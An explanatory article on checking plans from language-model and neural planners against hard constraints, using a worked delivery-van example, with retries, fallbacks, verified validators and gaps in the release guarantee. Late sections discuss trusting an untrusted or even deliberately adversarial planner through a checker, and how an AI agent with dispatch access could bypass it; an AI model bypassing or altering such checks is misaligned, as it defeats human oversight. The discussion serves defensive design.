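# Checking the output of a learned planner against hard constraints: retries, input reshuffling, fail-safe design and what is guaranteed

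## How a learned planner and a plan checker work together

A learned planner is a machine-learning system that produces plans, such as a delivery route, a factory schedule or a list of actions for a robot. A large language model can do this from a description in words. A neural routing solver, a network trained on many routing problems, does it from a list of coordinates. The plans are often good, but some break hard constraints, the rules every plan must satisfy. For example, a van might reach a shop after closing time, or two jobs might occupy one machine at once. A common remedy is to have an ordinary program, the plan checker, test each plan against the rules and let it through only if it passes. If the plan fails, the planner tries again.

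In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars, of 210 and 246 metres, along waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models had generated. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars.

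Stronger language models produce fewer bad plans, but they still produce some. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 360 new tasks in the style of an international planning competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. When a conventional planner fails, it normally returns no plan, but a language model may return a plan that does not work. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every language-model plan through VAL, a standard validation program, and discarded the ones that failed.

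### One van and three customers

An instance is one concrete problem given to the planner. In a small example, a van starts at position 0 on a straight road and travels one unit a minute. Customer A is at +10, B at +20 and C at −10, and stops take no time. The van must reach A by minute 40, B by minute 30 and C by minute 55. A plan is an order of visits, so there are six.

| Order | Reaches A (by 40) | Reaches B (by 30) | Reaches C (by 55) | Sum of arrival times | Result |
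|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | feasible |
| A-C-B | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 | B is 30 minutes late |
| B-A-C | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | feasible |
| B-C-A | 70 | 20 | 50 | 140 | A is 30 minutes late |
| C-A-B | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 | B is 10 minutes late |
| C-B-A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 | A and B are each 10 minutes late |

The three deadlines are hard constraints, which means every released plan must meet them, whatever the gain from breaking one. A plan that meets all three is feasible, and only A-B-C and B-A-C do. A dispatcher would prefer A-B-C because its arrival times add up to 80, compared with 100 for B-A-C. This is only a preference, so B-A-C is still acceptable even though it makes customer A wait twenty minutes longer.

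Some systems check hard constraints and preferences in different ways. *U-Define* (2026), a tool for making plans with a language model, passes hard constraints to a model checker, a program that tests a formal description of the plan against formal rules. A second language model rates the plan on the user's preferences. The user then sees the candidate plans with any broken rules listed beside them, so the model checker's results are only advisory. The systems discussed here instead reject any plan that fails the check.

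On this instance, the planner proposes C-A-B with probability 0.5, B-A-C with 0.3, A-B-C with 0.1 and A-C-B with 0.1, and it never proposes the other two orders. Its most likely proposal, C-A-B, fails the check, but the mistake is plausible. C-A-B is the shortest drive at 40 minutes, while every other order takes at least 50, and a planner whose training mostly rewarded short routes could easily produce it most often. The acceptance rate, which is the probability that one attempt passes the check, is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

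### The loop, step by step

The checker is a deterministic program that accepts or rejects a proposed plan. Together with the rules for what happens after a rejection, it forms the wrapper. In outline the whole thing is short:

```
repeat at most K times:
    output = planner(instance)
    plan   = parse(output)
    if parsing succeeded and checker(instance, plan) accepts:
        release plan and stop
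use the fallback
```

The first step, the proposal, is the random one. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, draws one at random, and repeats. Many routing solvers do the same with the next customer to visit. An operator can turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, so the model always picks the most probable piece. Even then, hosted models often give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how servers batch requests. The batch size varies with the load, and a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Users cannot see or control this, so the planner is still unpredictable to them.

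The wrapper next parses the planner's output into a form it can test. For example, if the output describes a van serving B first, turning back for A and finishing at C, the wrapper has to convert this to B-A-C. Sometimes the output contains no readable plan. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), a study of scheduling, distinguishes such outputs from readable schedules that violate a constraint. The wrapper treats both as failed attempts, but they need different fixes. Some designs use a language model for the translation, which adds a second random component to the loop. In those designs, the wrapper must release the translated plan that the checker tested, because the original text may describe a different plan.

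The check itself should be simple and repeatable. For the van, the checker adds up distances and compares three arrival times with three deadlines. The same plan for the same instance always gets the same verdict. *SAGE* (2026), a language-model planner for robot tasks in a simulated home, uses about 250 lines of hand-written rules for this step. Its verifier never calls a language model, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the plan. As a further precaution, the scheduling study's verifier recomputes everything from the original instance, shares no code with the solver or the programs that feed it, and ignores the solver's report of success.

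If the plan passes, the wrapper releases it and stops. If the plan is rejected, the planner tries again, up to a limit K called the retry budget. Designs differ in what input they give the planner on a retry. The simplest reuses the same input and relies on the planner sampling a different plan. Others add the checker's error messages or rewrite the input in an equivalent form, which is related to what software engineers call data diversity.

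When the retry budget runs out, a fallback takes over, such as a slower conventional solver or a human dispatcher. The loop in *SafeRun* (2026), which makes training plans for runners, also ends when it produces a valid plan or reaches a maximum number of iterations. However, its deterministic half builds the plan with a constraint solver as well as checking it, while the language model interprets the request.

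In any design, what happens when the allowed checks run out deserves a careful look. In the pseudocode for *SAGE*'s initial planning, each part of the plan gets a limited number of checks and is refined after each failure. When the last check fails, the routine refines the plan and keeps the result without checking it again. *SAGE* states that only valid plans reach the simulator. If this reading is right, that guarantee must depend on a later check, before execution.

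Suppose the planner has a budget of three draws for the van. It first draws C-A-B, which the checker rejects because the van reaches B at minute 40. The checker also rejects the second draw, A-C-B, which reaches B at minute 60. The third draw, B-A-C, passes, and the wrapper releases it. Another run on the same instance might yield A-B-C on the first draw, or C-A-B three times and then a call to the dispatcher. The outcome is random because the planner's proposals are random, even though the checker and the stopping rule are deterministic.

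### Where the design comes from

The earliest precursor of pairing a planner with a checker is the recovery block, a scheme for tolerating software bugs that dates to *System structure for software fault tolerance* (Randell, 1975). A programmer writes several versions of the same routine, called alternates, and one acceptance test. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, gives the syntax as *ensure* the test *by* the first alternate, *else by* the second, and so on, *else error*. If an alternate crashes, runs out of time or fails the test, the system restores the state from before that alternate started and runs the next one. If the last alternate fails, the whole block fails, and any enclosing block tries its own next alternate.

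Melliar-Smith's example is a sorting program with three routines, one for normal use and two in reserve. A test checks whether the result is in order and has the same sum as the original list. This takes less computation than confirming that the items themselves are unchanged, but it is a weaker test, because a faulty routine that turned the list 4, 1 into 2, 3 would pass. Melliar-Smith lets the designer decide how rigorous the test should be.

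The recovery block already has most of the elements of a planning wrapper, but there are two differences. After a rejection, a recovery block runs a different program, while a wrapper usually runs the same planner again and relies on chance to produce a different plan. Restoring the state, which takes up much of the NASA report, requires almost no work in a planning wrapper because no van has moved when the checker rejects a route.

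That second advantage disappears if the check comes too late. In 2011 Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, applied recovery blocks to robot planning, using two planners that worked from differently built models of the robot's actions. Their design included a plan analyser to test each plan before execution, but they left it out of the prototype because designing one was a separate research topic. The prototype therefore detected a bad plan only when the search ran out of time or the plan failed during execution. The researchers planted faults in one of the models and sent simulated rovers on photography missions. Adding the second planner reduced the share of failed missions by 41% in the three simpler worlds, but the robot with two planners, one of them faulty, still did worse than a robot with a single sound one. Powell and colleagues attributed this to the late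 detection, because by the time a plan had failed in execution, some goals could no longer be achievable.

In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016) suggest sampling again when a neural routing model produces an invalid route. They trained a network to produce short tours through a set of cities. In the basic problem, any order that visits each city once is valid, and the network can rule out repeat visits as it builds the tour, so they could simply draw up to 1,280,000 tours for one instance and keep the shortest. They also consider cities with time windows, like those the van faces, where working out which next steps still allow a feasible tour is not much easier than solving the whole problem. For these, they suggest penalising violations during training, and note that some infeasible tours need not matter because one can ignore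 them and sample again.

The remark was made in passing, and the experiments covered plain tours and the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit), with no time windows. The remark also assumes that feasible tours turn up reasonably often, which was still not a safe assumption a decade later. In *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested one neural method on tours with time windows and found every tour infeasible, an acceptance rate of zero, at which resampling would never produce a feasible tour.

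*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the standard reference for language models, proposed an architecture called LLM-Modulo. The language model generates a candidate plan, which a bank of critics then checks. Hard critics, such as VAL or a simulator, test correctness, while soft critics, which may themselves be language models, assess style and preference. A controller combines the critics' feedback into the next prompt, and the system outputs a plan only when it passes all the hard critics.

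One argument for pairing a language model with a plan checker was that language models planned badly. In the group's earlier tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. That argument is now weaker, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show. The other argument was that a language model cannot guarantee a correct plan, and this remains true however high the model scores. Corrêa and colleagues, who set out to refute the claim that language models cannot plan, still used an external validator to decide which plans were valid.

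### Two promises

A wrapper can provide two guarantees, which are easy to confuse. The release guarantee is that the wrapper never outputs an infeasible plan. The delivery guarantee is that it outputs a feasible plan within the allowed time or number of attempts. In the van example, the release guarantee means that the driver never sets out on C-A-B. The delivery guarantee means that the driver has a route, either A-B-C or B-A-C, by departure time.

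Fault-tolerance engineers have long distinguished fail-safe behaviour from continuity of service, and planning researchers similarly distinguish soundness from completeness. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the soundness of LLM-Modulo comes from its hard critics, and its completeness depends on whether the language model can generate the right candidates.

*Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to select a consistent set of software requirements. A deterministic validator checks each selection, and the system stops after at most 150 calls to the model. The paper guarantees that the process will halt and that, if the search converges, the specification will be structurally sound. It does not guarantee how often the search converges, which has to be measured.

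## Hard constraints and the checker that decides them

Both guarantees depend on the checker's verdicts. The release guarantee fails if the checker passes a plan that violates a hard constraint. Rejecting a plan that satisfies them all uses up one of the wrapper's attempts, which makes the delivery guarantee harder to keep.

### What makes a constraint hard

A hard constraint is a function that takes an instance and a plan and returns yes or no. For the van, one such function returns yes when the van reaches B by minute 30. If c<sub>i</sub>(x, p) is the output of constraint i for instance x and plan p, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, then p is feasible when c<sub>i</sub>(x, p) = 1 for every i. The size of a violation doesn't matter, so a plan that gets the van to B at minute 31 fails, as does one that gets it there at minute 60.

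Many plans are sequences of actions, and their constraints apply at every step. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) defines validity this way for nine kinds of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, a move is valid if the disk comes off the top of its peg and lands on an empty peg or a larger disk. A solution needs every move to be valid and all the disks to end up on the target peg, so one illegal move makes the whole plan infeasible, even if the final position is correct.

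A preference, such as the dispatcher's preference for short waits, only ranks plans. A penalty worsens a plan's score when the plan breaks a rule. Suppose a program scores each order by its driving time plus w points for every minute of lateness, and picks the order with the lowest score. A-B-C and B-A-C are never late and both score 50. C-A-B takes 40 minutes and reaches B ten minutes late, so it scores 40 + 10w. With w = 0.5 it scores 45, and the program picks this infeasible plan. Any w above 1 gives a feasible plan here, but the threshold depends on the distances and deadlines, so a weight that works on one instance can fail on another.

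Penalising violations only during training, as Bello and colleagues suggested, protects even less. It might cut the probability of C-A-B from 0.5 to 0.05, but when the planner proposes C-A-B, nothing stops the van from driving that route.

Some systems fall between these categories. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool for everyday users in which each rule has a strictness slider. The tool checks the plan against a random sample of the rules, with softer rules less likely to be included. A rule set to 50% is therefore not a hard constraint, because the same plan can fail on one run and pass on the next. Four of the twelve people in the user study were unsure what the percentages did. The tool's successor, *U-Define*, replaced the sliders with a choice between hard and soft.

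### False accepts and false rejects

A checker is sound if it never accepts an infeasible plan, and complete if it never rejects a feasible one. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a checker that rejects every plan is sound and one that accepts every plan is complete.

Suppose someone types B's deadline into the checker as 40 instead of 30. C-A-B reaches B at minute 40, so the checker now passes it, which is a false accept, and the driver arrives ten minutes after the real deadline. Because the planner proposes C-A-B half the time, the acceptance rate rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and anyone watching only that rate would think the system had improved.

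Now suppose B's deadline is right but someone has typed A's as 20 instead of 40. B-A-C reaches A at minute 30, so the checker rejects a good plan, which is a false reject. Only A-B-C still passes, and the acceptance rate drops to 0.1. This error doesn't make any delivery late, but the wrapper needs more attempts and calls the dispatcher more often. Retries also affect the two errors differently, because each new attempt is another chance for the checker to accept a bad plan.

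The original evaluator for the calendar task in Natural Plan, a collection of planning problems for language models, falsely rejected correct answers. The task has 1,000 scenarios in which the planner must find a time when everyone can attend a meeting of 30 minutes to an hour. Some scenarios have several valid solutions, but the evaluator compared each answer with a single stored one. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues noticed the problem and changed the evaluator to accept every valid time (*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, 2024).

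The same mistake in the van example would be to store A-B-C as the answer and reject B-A-C. On a benchmark, this makes a model's score too low. In a wrapper, it would make the planner redo a valid schedule. Comparing a plan with a stored answer also requires someone to have already solved the instance, which leaves little need for a planner. Testing the constraint itself, by checking whether the proposed time clashes with anyone's diary, avoids both problems.

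### Checking one plan and searching for one

To check a route that must reach twenty customers by their deadlines, the checker only adds up twenty travel times and makes twenty comparisons. Finding a feasible route can take far more work, because there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders. A computer that tested a billion orders a second would need 77 years to test them all. Good solvers skip most of the orders, but deciding whether any order meets all the deadlines is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but researchers widely believe that no method finds them quickly on every instance.

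Gundawar and colleagues put scheduling problems as a whole in the same class. They contrast them with classical planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, which is PSPACE-complete and so probably harder still. A classical plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and more than a million for twenty. Although a checker can replay each move almost instantly, it has to replay all of them.

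Checking a proposed plan is also much easier than showing that no feasible plan exists, which requires ruling out every possible plan. A checker that only judges proposed plans never has to do this, and established software sometimes gets it wrong. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) describes a mathematically verified translation of planning problems into logic. Tests using this translation showed that a state-of-the-art planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed.

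Some plans are also hard to check, partly because uncertainty means a single plan can play out in many ways. Suppose roadworks can add up to three minutes to one leg of the van's trip, but never to more than one leg a day. At worst, A-B-C reaches C at minute 53, within the deadline of 55. A simple checker might add three minutes to each of the three legs, get 59 and reject the plan. This checker is sound, because any plan that is on time with the exaggerated delays is also on time with the real ones, but it rejects both feasible orders.

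It would be easy to write a better checker for three legs. But real delays depend on the weather, the time of day and each other, and finding the exact worst case can require checking a huge number of combinations. A sound checker usually has to replace these combinations with a simpler set that contains them all, called an over-approximation, so it will reject some good plans.

Continuous motion raises the same difficulty. If a small robot moves at one metre per second and a checker tests its position every tenth of a second, the robot could clip the corner of a table between two tests. The robot is always within 5 cm of a tested position, so the checker can rule out collisions by treating every obstacle as 5 cm larger on all sides. But it will then also reject a path that safely clears the table by 3 cm.

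This compromise is not always necessary in continuous time. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) studies plans whose actions take time and can overlap. In its example, a lift's door must stay closed for the whole of a move, which covers infinitely many instants. But the facts in these planning problems change only when an action starts or ends, so the paper's validator can be exact by testing the rule once between each pair of neighbouring start and end times. VAL, the standard validator, requires the user to set a minimum time gap between actions that interfere with each other, and it rejects valid plans if that gap is too large.

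### A checker in eight passes

A practical checker often runs a series of tests, starting with the simplest. *Validated Intent Compilation for Constrained Routing in LEO Mega-Constellations* (Li, 2026) describes one for networks of satellites in low Earth orbit, using a simulated network of 400 satellites in 20 orbital planes. An operator types a request, such as keeping financial traffic away from the polar links with a delay under 80 milliseconds. A language model turns the request into a structured list of rules, called a "constraint program", and a separate router later works out the routes. The validator therefore checks the rules rather than the routes, and its hardest task is to determine whether any routing could satisfy all the rules at once.

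| Pass | What it tests | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schema | The program has all the required fields | A rule has no target |
| 2. References | Every satellite, plane and region exists | The program mentions satellite 454 |
| 3. Types | Each rule applies to the right kind of object | A delay limit applies to a satellite instead of a traffic flow |
| 4. Ranges | The numbers make sense | A latitude is above 90 degrees |
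| 5. Conflicts | The rules do not contradict each other | One rule disables a satellite and another routes traffic through it |
| 6. Physics | Each limit is physically possible | A delay limit is below 2 milliseconds, too short for a single hop |
| 7. Reachability | The remaining network is still connected | The rules disable at least half the satellites, which triggers a warning |
| 8. Witness | All the hard rules can hold together | São Paulo to New York must take 30 milliseconds, but the path with the fewest hops takes about 63 |

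The last pass is needed to catch requests like the São Paulo one. Thirty milliseconds is a reasonable number, both cities exist and the network connects them, so nothing looks wrong until the program tries to find a route. According to Li, 72% of infeasible requests got through before this pass existed.

The eighth pass tries to build a witness, which is a route that obeys every hard rule. The method depends on the rules. If they only remove satellites or links, a plain search of the remaining network is enough. If they limit delay, the validator uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the fastest path. Other standard algorithms handle limits on the number of hops, or requests for several routes that share no link. The validator accepts the program if it finds a witness and rejects it if none exists. It abstains on combinations of rules outside the five cases these methods cover.

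Li proves that the validator is sound, meaning that whenever it accepts a program, some routing satisfies all the program's hard constraints. This holds because the search runs on a network without the forbidden satellites and links, the algorithms respect the limits on delay and hops, and the validator never accepts a program outside the five cases.

In a test with 240 requests, 47 of them infeasible, the validator accepted 58 programs, rejected 54 and abstained on 128. It accepted none for the infeasible requests. This result is not fully independent, because only 30 of the 47 were labelled infeasible in advance. The eighth pass itself found the other 17, so it could hardly have accepted them. A separate shortest-path program agreed with 29 of the 32 rejections from this pass, and Li describes the other three as borderline. The network could have met 15 of the 32 rejected requests, but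 the language model had written limits that were too tight. The validator was right to reject those programs, but this did not help the operator.

The abstentions matter more, because when the validator abstains, the system falls back on conventional routing without a certificate that the hard rules can all be met at once. Eight of the 30 requests labelled infeasible went to this fallback. Under a strict release guarantee, abstentions would have to count as rejections, and only 58 of the 240 programs would be released.

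The witness proves that a good route exists, but the traffic may not take it. The router is a neural network that computes its own routes without taking the delay limits as an input. Li found no violations in four test scenarios, but the theorem does not cover the router's choices, so releasing the witness itself would be safer.

Checking takes almost no time. All eight passes together took a median of 0.72 milliseconds and at most 1.9 milliseconds, while the language model took 15.7 seconds on average to produce a program.

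### Model checkers and language-model judges

Li's rules come in ten fixed types, but model checking can handle a wider range. In VeriPlan and U-Define, users write their rules in ordinary English and a language model translates them into linear temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A cook might write that nobody should brown the meatballs before mixing the ingredients, which becomes "not browning, until mixing". The model checker then checks every state of the plan and lists the rules the plan breaks.

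The model checker is deterministic and can be sound for the formulas it receives. The weak point is the translation, because language models translate both the rules and the plan. Both tools turn each formal rule back into English and ask the user to confirm it, which catches some mistakes. In the evaluation of *U-Define*, the translations of 36 rules were on average 83% similar to versions written by a human, and the translations of three plans were 97% similar. These figures are based on how many characters differ, so they are a poor measure of whether the meaning was preserved. One rule said that the cook must get at least one snack during the cooking, but the translation required only that the cook get a snack at some point. A plan that served the snack after dinner would pass the model checker, which is a false accept because the plan breaks the original rule.

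In the first study of U-Define, half of the twelve participants reported frustration when the system misread a rule or missed a violation. In a second study, with six professionals, verification failed more often because many of their rules did not fit the logic. For example, a budget of $3,500 requires arithmetic, and a permit that takes a month requires a way to express durations. The checks were also slow, at about three minutes each.

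U-Define's language-model judge rates each plan from one to five stars on the soft preferences only. One participant asked how a plan that broke hard rules could get five stars. The rating was not strictly an error, but a user could easily take five stars to mean that the plan was safe to use.

A language-model judge is not a sound checker for hard rules, because its verdict can change with the order, length or appearance of the text, and no proof connects its approval to feasibility. Utsho and colleagues chose deterministic validators for their puzzles partly because a judge's verdict is only as reliable as the judging model. Researchers can estimate a judge's error rate on a set of examples, and for a strong model it may be low. Even so, the judge may accept some infeasible plans, and may do so more often when plans are unlike the examples. Judges are more useful for preferences such as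 "a relaxing pace", for which nobody can write a satisfactory yes-or-no function.

### Who checks the checker

A deterministic checker can also have bugs. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes VAL as executing the plan one action at a time, testing whether each action's preconditions hold, and then comparing the final state with the goal. This procedure is simple, but VAL is a C++ program with many speed optimisations, which make it hard to see whether the code matches the official rules of the planning language.

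In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL and 163 for INVAL, a validator whose author had aimed for clarity over speed. They then wrote a faster program and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid. The program is therefore sound, meaning it accepts only valid plans, and complete, meaning it accepts every valid plan for a well-formed problem. It was much faster than INVAL and roughly as fast as VAL.

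Comparing the three programs exposed several bugs. In the worst one, VAL treated the fact "P O AOB" as satisfying an action that required "P OA OB", possibly because the two are identical without spaces. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to build incorrect plans that VAL reported as valid. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition problems. INVAL ran forever on some problems with circular type definitions.

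A wrapper can handle crashes and endless loops by setting a time limit and treating any missing verdict as a rejection. This preserves the release guarantee, and the only loss is some good plans. The wrapper cannot correct a false accept, and ordinary testing may not reveal one, since the competition problems exposed the crashes but not the wrong verdicts. However, the false accept depends on an unusual combination of names, so it probably makes little difference to results such as those of Corrêa and colleagues, who relied on VAL.

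Later work extends the proofs to other kinds of planning. The validator by Abdulaziz and Koller has a similar if-and-only-if theorem for plans with durations. It agreed with VAL on every test and was slower, but never took more than a second. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) converts planning problems into Lean, another proof assistant, and proves that any plan verified in Lean is also correct for the original problem. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses the harder task of certifying that no plan exists.

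Language models can also write checkers. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the critics for their planning tasks and found that, after minor fixes to things like syntax, these worked as well as the existing ones. This makes checkers easier to build, but agreement with existing code is weak evidence of soundness because existing code can be faulty, as the calendar evaluator was.

Even a verified validator relies on unverified parts. Abdulaziz and Lammich list the parser, which reads the problem and the plan from a file, and the command-line interface, which displays the verdict. The work on unsolvability adds the proof assistant's core, the code generator, the compiler and the hardware. The proof also takes the written problem as given, so it does not rule out a wrong deadline or a missing rule.

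## What an accepted plan is guaranteed to be

The release guarantee therefore depends on more than a sound checker. Written out in full, the argument for it has five premises:

1. Every plan that leaves the wrapper has passed the checker.
2. The checker is sound for the constraints as someone encoded them.
3. Any plan that meets the encoded constraints meets the real requirements.
4. The data the checker uses describe the world in which the plan runs.
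5. Nothing alters the plan between the check and its execution.

If all five premises hold, no released plan breaks a requirement. Let x′ be the instance recorded in the computer and x the real situation on the road. If the wrapper releases plan p, the checker accepted p for x′ (premise 1), so c<sub>i</sub>(x′, p) = 1 for every encoded constraint i (premise 2). Plan p therefore meets every real requirement in the situation x′ describes (premise 3). That situation is x (premise 4), and the van drives p and no other plan (premise 5).

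None of the premises concerns the planner. If a program that picked one of the six orders at random replaced the van's planner, the acceptance rate would fall from 0.4 to 1/3, but the wrapper would still release only A-B-C and B-A-C. It would also release only those orders if someone had designed the planner to make the van late. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay by Andrew Dickson, calls this a "hugely important pattern". An untrusted AI supplies a design with a proof that it meets the stated goals, and a trusted system checks the proof with little computation before anyone uses the design.

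This only works if the planner cannot change the checker or its data, or change the plan after the check. If one of the premises is false, the outcome depends on the planner again. For example, if someone mistypes B's deadline as 40, a planner that proposes C-A-B half the time causes many late deliveries, while one that never proposes it causes none.

### Plans that bypass the checker

The guarantee holds only if every final plan has passed the checker. This condition failed in the system from Ahmed Ibrahim's *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring*, which selects software requirements from a catalogue. Ibrahim says that inconsistent combinations cannot bypass the validator, but in tests on 37 project descriptions with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, two of the final specifications contained a total of six errors of a kind the validator detects. The correction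 loop had ended before the model fixed them, and the component that writes the final document apparently used the rejected selection anyway. Ibrahim blames the limit of 150 model calls, but also reports that one of the two runs made only 101, so the exact cause is unclear.

With a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, all 37 runs ended with an accepted specification. A better planner makes failed runs rarer, but the next failed run could still produce a faulty document unless someone also changes what happens when a run fails. The 37 accepted specifications therefore don't confirm that the guarantee holds whichever model is used, although Ibrahim takes them as confirmation.

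Planning systems can have similar gaps. A timeout might return the best plan so far, a dispatcher might edit an accepted route by hand, or an AI agent with direct access to the dispatch software might send a route itself. Designers can't easily be sure they have found every such gap, so a safer design also enforces the rule in the van. The checker signs each accepted plan with a secret cryptographic key, and the van's navigation unit rejects any plan without a valid signature. If a plan bypasses the checker, the van stays in the depot instead of setting off on an unchecked route.

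### A missing rule

Suppose the van has fuel for 45 minutes of driving, but the checker has no rule about fuel. The checker accepts A-B-C, which takes 50 minutes. The van serves A and B on time, turns round and runs out of fuel at position −5, five minutes short of C. On B-A-C it would stop at the same spot. The checker applied its rules correctly, but they leave out the fuel limit, which the dispatcher needs. This kind of omission is called a specification gap.

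Adding a fuel rule would fix this, but it leaves no feasible plan, because the van only has enough fuel for the order C-A-B, which reaches B ten minutes late. The wrapper will then reject every proposal and call the dispatcher, who can fill the tank. This is much better than a stranded van, even though the acceptance rate drops to zero.

Finding the missing rules is harder than adding them. No proof can show that the list is complete, because people have not written down everything they require. Practical ways to find missing rules are to study past failures and to show people unusual plans that pass. For example, a dispatcher who looked at the longest accepted route might well ask whether the vehicle has enough fuel for it.

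Some requirements are also hard to turn into rules at all. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model labels words in a text and a deterministic validator can check the labels, for example against a dictionary. Tichý and colleagues write, "Validator acceptance and linguistic correctness are separate outcomes." For "saw" in "she saw him", the validator would accept the entry for the cutting tool because it is a real dictionary entry, but the right answer is "see".

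The results from Ibrahim's catalogue show the same separation. The larger model made no structural errors, but only 72% of the requirements it selected matched the reference answers, compared with 94% for the small model. These figures are rough, because only three of the 37 projects had hand-made reference answers and the rest were scored by keyword matching. Still, the larger model seems to have included more unrequested requirements, even though its specifications had the cleanest structure.

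### When the world changes after the check

Suppose the tank is full and the checker accepts A-B-C at 7:30. At 7:45 a burst pipe closes the road between A and B, and the detour adds 15 minutes. The van leaves at 8:00 and reaches B at minute 35, five minutes late. The rules were right, and so was the check when it ran, but the map was out of date by the time the van left. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

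The best response is to check again as late as possible. At departure, the wrapper can load the current map and rerun the checker, which is fast enough to add almost no delay. It can also check the rest of the route at every stop. Rechecking can't remove the problem entirely, because the pipe might burst a minute after the last check. A late rejection is also less useful than an early one, since the van may already be somewhere with no good way to continue.

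The other defence is to allow for some changes in advance, as in the roadworks example, by accepting a plan only if it meets the constraints in every situation in a set X. The premise about the data is then easier to satisfy, because the real situation only has to be somewhere in X. But fewer plans pass when X is larger. Both of the van's feasible orders reach C at minute 50, five minutes before the deadline, so both can tolerate a total delay of five minutes. If the checker allows for six minutes or more, as it would have to for burst pipes, it rejects every order and the van has no plan.

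Another plan can also make an accepted plan infeasible. Suppose two vans need the depot's only loading bay from 8:00 to 8:20, and the wrapper handles them as separate instances. If both checks look up the bay in the booking table at 7:30, when it is still free, both plans pass even though they can't both be carried out.

To prevent this, the wrapper can lock the bay's entry in the table, check the plan, record the booking and then remove the lock. The second check has to wait, and when it runs it shows the bay as taken. The planner should finish before the lock goes on, because proposing a plan usually takes far longer than checking one, and a lock held only for the check and the booking would barely delay anyone.

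Locks can cause deadlock when plans need several resources. One van's plan might hold the bay and wait for the forklift while another holds the forklift and waits for the bay, so neither can proceed. The standard fix is to make every plan lock resources in the same order. Alternatively, the wrapper can use a version number on the booking table instead of locks. It reads the number before the check and books the plan only if the number hasn't changed, comparing and booking in one indivisible step. If another plan was booked in the meantime, the wrapper checks again.

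Either method protects only the resources someone has listed. If a weak bridge is not in the table, the plans for ten vans can each pass a correct check and still put all ten on the bridge at once. This is another missing rule, one that should apply to the plans taken together.

### When the van drives a different plan

Even a correct check of current data is useless if the van then follows a different route, which can happen without any tampering. Suppose the planner's output contains the field "order" twice, first with C-A-B and then, as a correction, with A-B-C. If the checker's parser keeps the last value and the van's navigation unit keeps the first, the checker passes A-B-C but the van drives C-A-B. Parsers for JSON, a common data format, differ in how they treat repeated fields.

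As with translated plans, the wrapper can avoid this by releasing a fresh copy of the plan it checked instead of the original text. Checking the form that the machine will execute is better still. JPL's engineers did this for the Mars rover when they ran the actual drive commands through the virtual replica. If a program converts stops into turn-by-turn directions after the check, an error in that program can undo what the checker established. Checking the directions instead also tests the conversion.

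A signature on the executable file then protects it on the way to the van, because changing even one character invalidates the signature. The signed message should also identify the van and include the date and an expiry time, since yesterday's valid route could otherwise pass as today's. Dickson raises the same problem for AI systems in general, asking how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in a proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that full confidence also requires hardware that nobody has tampered with.

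### What the guarantee leaves open

A wrapper that never releases a plan satisfies the release guarantee, because the guarantee covers only released plans.

In the abstract of their paper on LLM-Modulo, Gundawar and colleagues write that "every output generated is guaranteed correct". In the introduction they make the weaker but more accurate claim that the critics have deemed every solution correct. A plan that passes the critics is guaranteed to be correct only if the critics are sound, the rules are complete and the data are accurate.

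Meeting Planning, one of their four tasks, shows the difference. The aim is to meet as many friends as possible in a day. As Gundawar and colleagues describe it, the only critic apart from the format check tests whether each meeting fits the friends' schedules and locations. A plan to meet one friend and then go home would pass, even if there was time to meet five.

The guarantee also applies only when the system outputs a plan. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a limit of ten rounds, the system found an acceptable itinerary for 43 of 180 travel requests and returned none for the other 137.

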